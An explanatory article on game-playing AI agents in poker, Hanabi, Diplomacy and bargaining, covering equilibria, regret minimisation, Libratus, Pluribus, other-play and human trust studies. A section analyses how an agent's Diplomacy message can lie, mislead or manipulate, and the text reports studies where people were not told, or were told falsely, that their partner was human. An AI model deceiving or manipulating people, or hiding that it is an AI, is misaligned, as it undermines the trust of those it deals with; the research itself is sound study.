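# What AI agents for Diplomacy, poker, Hanabi and bargaining show about cooperating with people they cannot trust

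## The games and the questions they test

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use poker, Hanabi, Diplomacy and bargaining games to study how a game-playing program, called an agent, should deal with people whose cards, plans or intentions it cannot see. The four games differ mainly in how far the players want the same thing. In two-player poker, the players want opposite things because each wins what the other loses. Hanabi players share a single score. Diplomacy and bargaining are mixed-motive games, which means the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. A player in these games needs help from somebody who may have good reason to refuse it, or to promise it and then break the promise.

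Game-playing AI won its best-known victories in chess, Go and two-player poker, where the players are pure opponents and an agent needs nothing from the other side. In Diplomacy, Hanabi and bargaining, an agent has to work with an untrusted partner, meaning someone whose help is useful but whose goals, skill or promises it can't be sure of.

### One turn of each game

Much poker research uses Texas hold'em with two players. Each hand starts with two forced bets, the small blind and the big blind, and each player receives two private cards. The players then take turns to fold (give up the hand and the money already in the pot), call (match the current bet) or raise the bet. Three public cards follow, then a fourth, then a fifth, with a round of betting after each deal. If neither player folds, both show their cards, and the player with the better five-card hand from the private and public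 cards wins the pot. Under the rules in *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018), the two players swap positions after each hand, so neither keeps the advantage of acting last.

If a player bet only with the best hands, the opponent would soon learn to fold every time that player bet. Good players therefore also bluff by betting on poor cards, but constant bluffing fails too. Brown and Sandholm (2017), whose program Libratus beat four leading professionals, write that hidden information makes a game harder partly because the value of an action depends on how often the player takes it.

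In Hanabi the players hold their cards facing outward, so each sees everyone's hand except their own. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, give the rules. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and the team tries to build a stack in each colour, from 1 up to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. On a turn a player does one of three things:

- gives a hint, by pointing out all the cards of one colour or one rank in another player's hand, which uses up one of the team's eight information tokens
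- discards a card, which recovers a token
- plays a card, which succeeds if it is the next one its stack needs, and otherwise costs the team one of its three lives.

A team that loses all three lives scores zero. There are too few tokens to identify every card, so players have to infer more from a hint than it literally contains. Suppose Ann sees that Ben holds a red 1, which the team needs, and a yellow 1, which it does not. If she points out his 1s, he will not know which to play. If she points out his red card instead, he learns only its colour, but he can infer that she would probably not have used a token on it unless he could play it.

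Diplomacy has seven players, each running a European power on a map of 75 provinces. The first to control 18 of the 34 provinces that are supply centres wins. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu et al., 2019) sets out the rules in detail. At the start of a turn, the players write to one another privately, and nothing they agree is binding. They then write orders in secret, one for each army or fleet, and reveal them together. A unit can hold its place, move, support another unit, or (if it is a fleet) carry an army over water. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province needs support, which can come from another country. For example, either a French army in Marseille or a German army in Munich can support a French move from Paris to Burgundy. Much of the negotiation is about such support, and a player relying on it learns whether it came only when the orders are revealed.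 Players call the messages "press", and no-press Diplomacy is the same game without them.

When a game of Diplomacy ends in a draw, one common scoring rule squares each player's number of supply centres and divides it by the sum of all seven players' squares. The scores always add up to one, so a player can gain only if others lose, but England and France can both gain at Germany's expense. This gives players a reason to form alliances and also to betray them, since England may do better next year with Germany.

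The bargaining game comes from *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017). Two people see the same five to seven items (books, hats and balls) and have to divide them. Each person's values for the items are private and total 10 points for the whole set. Suppose the items are one book, two hats and three balls. Ann values the book at 8 and each hat at 1. Ben values the book at 1 and each ball at 3. If Ann takes the book and hats and Ben takes the balls, they score 10 and 9, but neither knows at the start that such a good deal exists. On each turn, a player either sends a message in ordinary English or declares that the two have agreed. After that declaration, each player enters the division separately. Both get nothing if their entries conflict or if they walk away.

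| Game | Do interests agree? | Can players talk? | Do promises bind? | Do players meet again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player poker | No | Only through their bets | There are none to keep; a bet, once made, stands | Often, over thousands of hands |
| Hanabi | Completely | Only through hints and other moves | There are none, only habits that partners may share | Every round; later games may be with regulars or strangers |
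| Diplomacy | In part, and the overlap shifts | Yes, in private (except in no-press) | No | Every turn; in anonymous leagues they cannot recognise each other in the next game |
| Two-party bargaining | In part | Yes, freely | Only the final division, if both enter the same one | Usually not |

### Policies, equilibria and talk

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, part of a poker policy might be to always raise with two aces, and to raise one time in ten with a seven and a two, folding otherwise.

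A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each throw with probability one third. If one player favoured rock, the other could gain by playing paper, but when a player chooses all three equally often, every reply does equally well. An equilibrium is not always a good outcome. Bard and colleagues mention the "babbling equilibrium", in which nobody tries to convey anything and nobody listens. No player gains by starting to talk, because the others would ignore it, or by starting to listen, because there is nothing to hear.

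Self-play means training an agent by having it play against or with copies of itself. A rock-paper-scissors agent that starts out playing rock too often faces copies that do the same, so it learns to play paper. Soon the copies play paper too often, and scissors starts to win more often. The agent's current policy may keep cycling, but under suitable learning rules its average over all rounds approaches playing each move a third of the time.

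Behavioural cloning trains a model on human records to predict what people did. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) applied it to more than 147,000 Hanabi games from the website hanab.live. The model learned to predict a player's next action from everything that player had observed so far. Such a model picks up human habits, but it does poorly in positions that the records do not cover.

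Cheap talk is communication that uses up no resources and binds nobody. "I won't attack you this year" is cheap talk in Diplomacy, but a hint in Hanabi is not, because it uses up a token and the rules require it to be true.

### Why self-play cannot lose on average between two opponents

A game is zero-sum if the players' winnings always add up to zero. It is balanced if the rules favour neither side or the players take turns in the better seat. In a balanced two-player zero-sum game, a player who uses an equilibrium policy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) trace this result to John von Neumann's 1928 work.

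The reasoning is short. Write u(x, y) for the first player's average winnings when she uses policy x and her opponent uses policy y. He wins −u(x, y). Let x\* and y\* be an equilibrium. By definition he cannot gain by leaving y\*, and because his gains are her losses, she cannot lose by his leaving it:

u(x\*, y) ≥ u(x\*, y\*) for every policy y.

The right-hand side is the value of the game, v. If the two players are in identical positions, v must be zero, because they can expect equal amounts that add up to zero. If one seat is better, a player earns v there and −v in the other seat, and these cancel when the players alternate. In both cases, a player using x\* can expect at least to break even.

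Self-play is a way to find x\*. Given enough computing power, certain self-play algorithms converge to an equilibrium in any finite game of this kind. It does not matter which equilibrium they find, because if two players solve the game separately and reach different answers, their policies still form an equilibrium together. The agent therefore does not need to know anything about its opponent or trust them.

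This protects a player against loss but does not guarantee a win. *DeepStack* (2017), a paper on another poker program, gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where a perfect equilibrium player only breaks even against someone who almost always throws rock. In poker, by contrast, many actions lose money even against an opponent who does not try to exploit them. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models against a near-equilibrium agent that does not adjust to its opponents. All 14 lost, the best by 16 big blinds per hundred hands.

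### Why the guarantee fails when partners need each other

Now suppose that both players receive the same score, u(x, y), as they do in Hanabi. The definition of an equilibrium is unchanged, but the inequality turns round:

u(x\*, y) ≤ u(x\*, y\*) for every policy y.

A partner who departs from y\* cannot raise the score and may lower it sharply. Self-play measures how well x\* does with a copy of itself, but does not guarantee any minimum score with other partners.

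A toy problem called the lever game isolates the difficulty. Two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. A match on one particular lever scores 0.9, and a match on any of the other nine scores 1. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), self-play agents earned the full 1.0 with their training partners but failed completely with agents from separate training runs. Each pair had settled on one of the nine equally good levers, and a stranger could not work out which one from the game alone. Each pair had formed a convention, a shared but arbitrary rule for what an action or message means.

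Two people might coordinate by both pulling "the first lever", but that works only if they count the levers in the same order. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) rules this out in a version for language models. All the levers give the same reward, and each player sees the lever numbers in a different random order that stays fixed from round to round. The players therefore have to build a convention from what happens as they play.

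The guarantee no longer holds with more than two players, even when every player is out for themselves. Brown and Sandholm (2019) illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Even spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many ways to space players evenly. If each player independently chooses one of these arrangements and takes their place in it, the players will probably not be evenly spaced. Agents can still play well without the guarantee, and the same paper reports that Pluribus, an agent trained by self-play, beat elite professionals at six-player poker. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues suggest in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) that self-play worked because poker offers few chances to cooperate.

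Diplomacy allows many possible conventions, and self-play agents have done badly there with people even when nobody can send messages. The problem is clearer when players can send them. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues observe that an agent that learned to communicate only with its copies would almost certainly not arrive at English. Lewis and colleagues found a milder form of this in the bargaining game. Their agents began with human English but drifted away from it when both sides of a practice conversation kept learning. More computing power doesn't solve the problem, because a private code works perfectly well between copies and so gives the agent no error to correct.

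### One message, five readings

Once an agent shares a language with people, it can use it well or badly. Suppose England has a fleet in the English Channel and France has an army in the neighbouring port of Brest. England writes to France: "I'm taking my fleet out of the Channel this turn. You could send the army in Brest east against Germany. I need an answer now."

If England has already decided to leave the fleet where it is, the first sentence is a lie, a statement the speaker believes is false and makes so that the listener will believe it. If England instead plans to move the fleet into Brest as soon as the army has gone, the sentence is true, but the message is still deceptive because it creates the false belief that France is safe, to serve England's own ends. People can deceive through omissions and misleading truths as well as lies.

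England may also have meant what it said, then kept the fleet in place after hearing from Germany that France was planning to attack London. This is a broken commitment but not a lie, because a commitment is broken whenever the speaker does not take a stated action, whatever the reason. There can also be a lie without a broken commitment, if England lies about leaving, then changes its mind and leaves.

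In the innocent case, the fleet sails to the North Sea and England gives a reason for going east that France can check on the board, such as that Germany has left Munich empty. This is honest persuasion, even if the move also suits England. Manipulation means steering someone's choice by deception or pressure rather than by reasons they could examine. The lie and the misleading truth are both manipulation if France acts on them. The truthful version may be too, if England demanded an answer "now" only to stop France from looking at the board or asking Germany.

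England writes the same words in each case, but its plan at the time, the orders it then gives, and how much chance France has to think all differ. Of these, only the orders become public. Anyone with a record of the game can therefore count broken commitments, but identifying a lie requires evidence of what the speaker intended. Human players leave little such evidence, but an agent may leave more if it stores its plans. Cicero, Meta's agent for Diplomacy with messages, does this when it bases a message on the moves it intends.

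The phrase "for one's own ends" keeps the definition of deception from covering the finesse, a Hanabi tactic that Bard and colleagues describe. Ann gives Carl a hint that leads him to think, wrongly, that he can play his red 2. Ben, whose turn comes before Carl's, sees that this would be a mistake and concludes that he must be holding the missing red 1. He plays it, which makes Carl's red 2 playable. Carl held a false belief for one turn, but the team played two cards for one hint token, which Carl wanted as much as Ann did.

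### "Untrusted" in each direction

What an agent can take for granted about the other players depends on the game. A poker agent playing its equilibrium policy against one opponent does not rely on that opponent for anything. Hanabi players share a score, so the agent can be sure of its partner's goodwill, but not of their skill or habits. It may not know, for example, whether this person will read a hint about a red card as an instruction to play it. A bargaining partner may misstate what the items are worth to them. A Diplomacy partner may misunderstand the agent or misstate what they want, and may also promise support and then attack.

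The person faces the same uncertainty about the agent, with less information. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues note that a Diplomacy agent has to allow both for players who break their word and for players who doubt the agent's word. A truthful offer achieves nothing if the recipient does not believe it, and a human player cannot inspect the program's plans. In the research games, people often could not tell that they were dealing with a program. Cicero's opponents saw no usernames during play. The website they played on had announced that some games might include AI agents, but nobody told them that this one did. Lewis and colleagues told the people who bargained with their agents that the other party was human.

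## Poker: playing safely without trust

An equilibrium policy protects a poker player against any single opponent, honest or not, but it has to include bluffs. For a simple case, a few lines of algebra are enough to calculate how often to bluff.

### How often to bluff

Suppose all the cards are out and the pot holds P dollars. Ann has either a hand that is sure to win or one that is sure to lose. Ben has a middling hand, which beats her weak hands and loses to her strong ones. If Ann bets B, Ben can fold at no further cost or pay B to call. A call wins him P + B if she is bluffing and loses him B if she is not. If a fraction q of Ann's bets are bluffs, calling earns him on average

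q(P + B) − (1 − q)B.

Ben does best by always calling when this is positive and always folding when it is negative. Ann makes it zero by setting q = B/(P + 2B), so that Ben does equally well whether he calls or folds.

Ben can likewise call often enough that Ann gains nothing by bluffing. A bluff wins the pot, P, if he folds and loses her bet, B, if he calls. If he calls with probability c, a bluff earns (1 − c)P − cB on average, which is zero when c = P/(P + B). For a bet the size of the pot, Ben should call half the time, and one third of Ann's bets should be bluffs.

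With $100 in the pot and a $100 bet, Ann bets two strong hands for every weak one. If Ben always calls, she wins $200 twice and loses $100 once. If he always folds, she wins $100 three times. Either way she makes $300 over the three hands, so she doesn't need to know what kind of player Ben is.

Ann also doesn't break her word when she bluffs. A bet is not a claim about the bettor's cards, and the rules that both players accepted allow anyone to bet on any hand. If Ben knows Ann's policy, he correctly believes that one in three of her bets is a bluff, but he can't tell which. A bluff may well deceive an opponent who thinks Ann bets only on strong hands, but her $300 doesn't depend on that. A false promise in Diplomacy, by contrast, works only if somebody believes it.

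Poker programs can learn to bluff without being told to mislead. In *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker*, Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg (2025) trained two agents against each other for 100,000 games of a small poker variant. One learned by trial and error which actions were profitable. The other used counterfactual regret minimisation, the method behind most strong poker programs. Both bluffed in 100,000 test games after training. The second agent bluffed more often, but opponents folded to both agents' bluffs at about the same rate. The training was too short to reach an equilibrium, so these rates are weak evidence about ideal play.

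### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) is a form of self-play. The program starts with random play and repeats four steps:

1. It plays a simulated hand against itself, using its current policy for each player.
2. At each decision one player made, it works out what every other available action would have earned. The difference between an action's result and the policy's average result is the regret for that action, and the program adds it to a running total.
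3. It shifts probability towards the actions with the highest total regret.
4. It keeps an average of its policies over all the hands so far.

The program can do the second step because it controls both players and can compute how each would have replied. In a full game, an untaken action would have led to more decisions, and the program follows those too.

Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, give the update for a single decision, a rule called regret matching. If action a would have earned v(a), and the current policy π chooses each action b with probability π(b), then

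new regret(a) = old regret(a) + v(a) − Σ π(b)v(b).

The next policy gives each action with positive regret a probability proportional to that regret, and gives the other actions zero probability. If no action has positive regret, all actions are equally likely.

Here is the rule applied to Ben's choice with a $100 pot and a $100 bet. In these three hands, Ann bluffs once and has a strong hand twice.

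| Hand | Ben's chance of calling | Ann's hand | Calling earns | Folding earns | Total regret for calling | Total regret for folding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Weak | +200 | 0 | +100 | −100 |
| 2 | 100% | Strong | −100 | 0 | +100 | 0 |
| 3 | 100% | Strong | −100 | 0 | +100 | +100 |

The two regrets are now equal, so under the formula Ben calls half the time in the fourth hand. If Ann bluffed more than one time in three, his regret for not calling would become the larger of the two, and he would call more often. In training, her policy would then adjust to his.

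Total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of hands, so playing a hundred times as many hands cuts the regret per hand to about a tenth. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average policy approaches an equilibrium as the regret per hand shrinks.

### Libratus

Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, too many for a computer to visit even once. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* ("heads-up" means two-player) describes how Libratus handled this. It first used CFR to solve a simplified game with fewer bet sizes and with similar hands grouped together. On the last betting round, for example, it sorted 2.4 billion combinations of cards into 1.25 million groups. This produced a rough policy for the whole game, called the blueprint. Libratus followed the blueprint early in a hand. From the third betting round at the latest,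 it solved the rest of the hand again in finer detail during play.

This real-time search can go wrong if it relies on a prediction of the opponent. Earlier programs assumed that the opponent would follow the blueprint, so an opponent who played differently could exploit them. Libratus instead let the imagined opponent choose, for each hand they might hold, between playing on against the new policy and taking that hand's value under the blueprint. If the new policy were weak against some hand, an opponent holding it would play on, so the solver had to protect against every hand. The blueprint values are only estimates, but Brown and Sandholm prove that if the estimates are off by at most Δ, a worst-case opponent gains at most 2Δ more against the new policy than against the best possible policy for that part of the game.

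They also measured the difference in small poker games, where they could calculate exactly how much a policy would lose to a worst-case opponent. In one game, search that relied on the prediction cut this loss from 9.1 big blinds per hundred hands to 0.6, while the safe method cut it to 2.3. In a larger game, search that relied on the prediction raised the loss from 4.1 to 39.7, while the safe method lowered it to 1.0.

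In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in two-player poker. The professionals shared a $200,000 prize fund, most of which was divided according to their results. Libratus won 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands and finished ahead of each of the four. If the hands are treated as independent, the probability of winning by that much through luck was 0.0002.

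In an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Noam Brown recalls that the researchers gave the professionals a log every evening of all the hands Libratus had held that day. Players normally see perhaps a third of an opponent's hands. An equilibrium policy loses nothing when the opponent learns it, and this match came close to testing that. The test was not clean, because each night Libratus worked out better replies to bet sizes that the professionals had used often and its blueprint had covered poorly.

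Brown also remembers bets many times the size of the pot, which left professionals who held the second-best possible hand thinking for five minutes. Few strong players made such bets at the time. By the formulas above, nearly half of all bets of ten times the pot (10 in 21) can be bluffs, and the other player should call only one time in eleven. If the bets are perfectly balanced, a player whose hand beats only the bluffs earns the same by calling as by folding.

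### The cost of exploiting an opponent

Libratus used the professionals' bets to find gaps in its own policy. It did almost nothing to find and exploit mistakes in their play, although a player who does this can win more.

If Ann notices that Ben always calls, she should stop bluffing. Over the same three hands, she then wins $200 twice and gives up the weak hand without losing anything, for a total of $400 instead of $300. But if Ben notices and starts to fold, she wins only $100 twice. She has exchanged a certain $300 for either $400 or $200, depending on what Ben does next, and he may have been calling to set this up. To exploit an opponent, a player has to rely on a prediction about them, which the opponent can exploit in return.

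Brown and Sandholm note that there are limited ways to exploit an opponent without taking this risk. They add that, outside small games, existing methods require too many hands to exploit opponents as well as people do. Their next program, Pluribus, did not adapt to its opponents.

### Six players and no guarantee

Pluribus played six-player hold'em and required far less computing to build than Libratus. Its blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core-hours, and cost about $144 in rented computing. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) puts Libratus at more than 15 million core-hours.

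Searching to the end of every hand would have taken too much computation, so Pluribus looked a limited distance ahead and estimated what would follow. In that estimate, each player could choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand: the blueprint, or a version of it biased towards folding, calling or raising. A lopsided plan therefore scored badly in the search, because opponents could choose a continuation that exploited it. Pluribus also worked out what it would do with every hand it might be holding before it acted on the one it had, which kept its bets from giving away its cards.

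Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two formats against players who had each won more than $1 million at poker. They used a statistical correction to reduce the effect of luck on the results.

| Format | Hands | Pluribus's winnings per hundred hands | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluribus and five professionals, drawn each day from a pool of 13 | 10,000 over 12 days | 4.8 big blinds | 2.5 |
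| Five copies of Pluribus and one professional | 10,000 (two professionals, 5,000 each) | 3.2 big blinds | 1.5 |

Both results are about two standard errors above zero. That is good evidence that Pluribus was winning, though much weaker than the evidence for Libratus, and it leaves the size of the advantage uncertain. In the first format, each professional kept the same alias throughout, so players could study each other's play. The professionals had 12 days to find a weakness in Pluribus's policy, which never adapted to them. In the second, the copies of Pluribus had no information about who else was at the table and could not deliberately collude.

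These wins had no theoretical guarantee, because with three or more players CFR may not reach an equilibrium, and even an equilibrium policy may not be safe. MacQueen and Wright (2023) give a small example in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*. Two players can each attack the other or attack a third, who can defend or relax. It is an equilibrium for the first two to attack each other while the third relaxes, since no player gains by changing strategy alone. But if the first two both switch to attacking the third, they gain at that player's expense, even though it is still playing its equilibrium strategy.

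Pluribus may have avoided this problem because poker offers few chances to cooperate. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) points out that players often fold early, leaving only two in the hand, and that the rules forbid collusion.

MacQueen and Wright make this explanation measurable. Suppose a game with n players is almost a set of separate two-player contests where one player wins what the other loses. Let δ be the largest error in any player's payoff from treating the game that way, and let γ be the most a player could gain by changing policy in any one contest. Then the payoff of a policy learned by self-play is at most (n − 1)γ + 2δ lower against new opponents than against its training partners.

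MacQueen and Wright tested the idea on a three-player poker game with eight cards. Among the policies that CFR produced, δ averaged 0.009 and γ averaged 0.004, which limits the loss to about 0.026 units of payoff. Both numbers were much higher in a toy version of Hanabi. The poker limit applies to opponents who also learned by self-play, so it does not cover everything a person might do. Texas hold'em is too large for the same calculation, so they offer their explanation for that game as a conjecture.

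### General language models in 2026

General-purpose language models have learned a lot about poker from their training text, but they have had trouble applying it. All 14 that Provost and colleagues tested lost to a near-equilibrium program. In one hand against that program, Claude Opus 4.6 held three fours but described its cards as a king and a queen with no pair. Li and colleagues argue that a model may also apply the wrong principle when it has learned several relevant ones.

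In PokerSkill, an ordinary program labels the situation, looks up expert players' written advice for it and rules out poor options. The language model then chooses among the rest. Against the same near-equilibrium opponent, this cut GPT-5.5's losses from 13.2 big blinds per hundred hands to 5.7, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 20.4 to 8.0. Both still lost, but by less than Slumbot, a strong conventional poker program, which lost 19.4.

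A fixed opponent of this kind tests how safely a model plays. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tournament designed to study whether models can also learn an opponent's habits. Ten models played 900,000 hands of two-player hold'em, 20,000 for each pair. They played every deal twice, swapping seats so that each model played both sets of cards. The models were instructed to play close to an equilibrium and depart from it only to exploit an opponent. Play ran in blocks of 100 hands, and each model could read the full record of earlier hands in the block, including the cards its opponent had folded.

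GPT-5.2 came first, winning 46.6 big blinds per hundred hands (95% interval 40 to 54), and was the only model to beat all nine others. GPT-5 mini came last, losing 94.9. Grok 4 came third, winning 27.1, but had a winning record against only three opponents. It made its money by beating weak players heavily, and won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describe this as exploiting weaker opponents, but it does not show that Grok 4 learned their habits. When Grok 4 was in the big blind and the other player raised, it raised again 57% of the time, far more than any other model. A player who did that to everyone would also win a lot from opponents who responded badly, without learning anything about them. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing a model's early and late hands within a block, but the published results are totals for whole matches.

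Other results also depended heavily on how the two players' styles matched up. GPT-5 mini raised 98% of the time when it acted first, and most opponents profited from this, but it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which folded its big blind to a raise 44% of the time, more often than any other model. Constant raising makes money against a player who folds that much, whether or not the raiser has noticed the folding. The tournament used leading models as of February 2026, and newer ones may adapt better.

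## Hanabi: working with a partner whose habits are unknown

Self-play agents score almost perfectly in Hanabi when paired with copies of themselves, partly because they invent private codes. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a hint about blue cards, which can come to mean "play your leftmost card". The code is efficient because one hint then conveys an instruction as well as which cards are blue. But a new partner cannot learn the code before receiving the first hint.

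*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* describes agents that interpreted the same hint differently. Researchers trained 12 agents separately with the same self-play method, called SAD. One agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card". Another took that hint to mean "play your second card", which loses the team a life if the card doesn't fit. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 when playing with copies of themselves and 2.52 when playing with one another.

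The 2.52 is a cross-play score, which measures how well an agent plays with partners it didn't train with. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of doing well in cross-play from the first game, without talking or practising together beforehand. The agents' designers are allowed to agree on a general training method, but not on how to play the particular game.

### The lever game and other-play

In the lever game described earlier, a match earns 1.0 on nine of the levers and 0.9 on the tenth. If an agent and a stranger have each settled on one of the nine, they match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. Choosing the tenth lever earns 0.9 every time if the stranger also sees that it is the only one they can both single out. Self-play never settles on it, because an agent playing with a copy of itself earns more from the other levers.

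Other-play changes what the agent learns to maximise. With u(x, y) again as the players' shared score, self-play maximises u(x, x). Other-play instead maximises

the average of u(x, φ(x)) over all relabellings φ,

where a relabelling swaps things that the rules treat alike, such as two of the nine levers. Suppose an agent pulls the odd lever with probability p and otherwise pulls one of the nine. Relabelling spreads its partner's other pulls evenly over the nine levers, so the expected score is

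0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9.

This is 0.11 when p = 0 and reaches its maximum of 0.9 when p = 1, so the agent learns to pull the odd lever.

In Hanabi the five colours are interchangeable. Other-play relabels them at random, separately for each player, in every training game, so one player's blue may be the other's red. A code that depends on blue then fails during training, and the agent drops it. Other-play raised the SAD agents' average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. The score reached 22.07 when the agents also learned to predict which of their own cards they could play.

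Other-play requires the designer to know the game's symmetries in advance. It also can't rule out a code that treats all colours alike, because shuffling the colours doesn't change it. For example, one of the other-play agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

The researchers also recruited 20 people from a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent, and two people played each deck, one with each agent. Teams that lost all three lives kept their points. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent, losing all their lives in 45% of games, and 9.15 with the self-play agent, losing them all in 85%. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random start of their training, so its cross-play score with such similar partners was a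 poor guide to how it would do with people.

### Off-belief learning

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) controls what an agent may infer from its partner's moves. The paper uses the term "grounded information" for what a hint literally reveals, such as a card's colour. Any further inference, such as that the card is playable, depends on a shared convention.

In self-play, the meaning of a hint is circular. Ann gives it because of how Ben will read it, and Ben reads it according to when Ann gives it, so many different codes are stable. Off-belief learning breaks the circle by making different assumptions about the past and the future:

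1. Start with a policy, π₀, that chooses its moves at random.
2. Record many games between random players, and train a model to predict a player's hidden cards from what that player has seen. A random player's hint reveals only its literal content, so the model learns to read nothing more into it.
3. Train a new policy, π₁. At each decision, draw a possible hand from the model, try an action, and simulate the next turns with both players using π₁.
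4. Shift π₁ towards the actions that score best in these simulations.

The agent therefore interprets every past move as if a random player had made it, but expects sensible play from now on. It learns to give useful facts, because its partner will act on them. If Q(a) is the expected score of action a under these assumptions, the new policy is

π₁(a) = exp(Q(a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(b)/T),

where the sum runs over all available actions b, and a small T makes the agent nearly always choose the best one. Hu and colleagues prove that each π₀ leads to exactly one π₁. The beliefs about the past depend only on π₀, so it is possible to work backwards from the last move and find a single answer at each step. In principle, agents from separate training runs should all end up with the same policy.

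A small game shows how self-play and off-belief agents differ. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game and take 1 point. Bob can take half a point instead of guessing. Self-play agents use the light, but some learn that "on" means cat and others that it means dog. When separately trained agents are paired, they win 10 points about half the time and lose 10 otherwise, averaging around zero. Off-belief agents remove the barrier and always earn 5.

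Purely literal play wastes points in Hanabi if the players share a code. Hu and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with the level-1 policy, π₁, in place of the random policy. A level-2 agent assumes that its partner's past moves came from a level-1 player, who shares useful facts. If the partner passes up a move that looks good, the level-2 agent infers that the partner can see a reason against it. Levels 3 and 4 each add another step of this reasoning.

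| Agent | Average score with itself | With separately trained agents of the same kind | With a model cloned from human games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play (SAD) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The level-1 agent scored nearly 21 without any conventions. It had enough information to identify both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards it played. The last column uses a behavioural-cloning model as a substitute for people, but that model plays erratically.

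### Team score and trust

Even in Hanabi, where nobody has reason to doubt the agent's motives, people can distrust it because they can't tell what it is doing. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 29 people. After a practice game, each person played three games with an other-play agent and three with SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules based on common human conventions. They did not know which agent they were playing with. They rated it after every game and compared the two at the end.

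The scores with the two agents did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but people strongly preferred SmartBot, rating it more favorably on nearly every measure, including trust. Their ratings of how well the agent played were not significantly correlated with the score. According to MIT's news article about the study, *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, people found the learned agent unpredictable and unreliable even when the team did well. The study had only 29 participants, so it could have missed a modest difference in score.

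That left open whether people disliked learned agents in general or just this one. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents with 241 people. Each person played four games with each of two unidentified agents and earned more money for higher scores. Off-belief agents received some of the highest teamwork ratings, so people can like a learned partner. People again rated the other-play agent poorly, although it had the highest average score of the eight when paired with unrelated AI agents.

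The correlation between team score and teamwork rating was 0.35, but it fell to 0.20 when the researchers left out an agent that moved at random. Squaring these correlations shows that the score accounted for 12% of the variation in ratings with that agent included and 4% without it.

Visible blunders seem to have mattered more. Participants could press a button marked "Partner's Last Move was Questionable". Of the presses that followed an agent playing a card, 43% came when the agent's information already showed that the card would fail. In games between AI agents, such plays made up only about 1% of moves. Siu and colleagues also looked for features of an agent that predict its rating, but those results are tentative because they had only eight agents, three of them levels of off-belief learning.

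An agent might therefore win more trust by avoiding moves that look bad to the person, but it would lose points whenever the person had misjudged a good move. Siu and colleagues suggest explaining such moves in advance instead. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023) offers some support for that. Researchers trained Hanabi agents to follow a strategy written in ordinary language, and people coordinated with the agents much better when they knew what the instruction was.

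Questionnaires about trust are still being developed. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) used Hanabi to develop two scales for rating a partner. Each of the 94 Hanabi players played two games with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned agent.

### Learning conventions from human games

Another approach is to learn people's conventions from records of their games. The obvious method is to train a model to imitate human play, then train an agent to score well with this clone. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, using about 240,000 games from the website Board Game Arena. The clone averaged 19.72 when paired with itself, and the agent averaged 23.19 when paired with the clone. Hu, Wu and colleagues suspected that the agent had partly learned to exploit quirks of the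 clone that real people do not share.

They therefore built a second agent using piKL, a planning method that balances expected score against staying close to a model of human play. They used piKL to imitate people of different skill levels, to train a partner for those imitations, and to check for serious mistakes during play.

In the main test, 56 people each played one game with a human expert, one with the simpler agent and one with the piKL agent, in random order. The experts had all played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. Everyone had a random username, and the agents paused before moving so that their speed would not reveal that they were AI.

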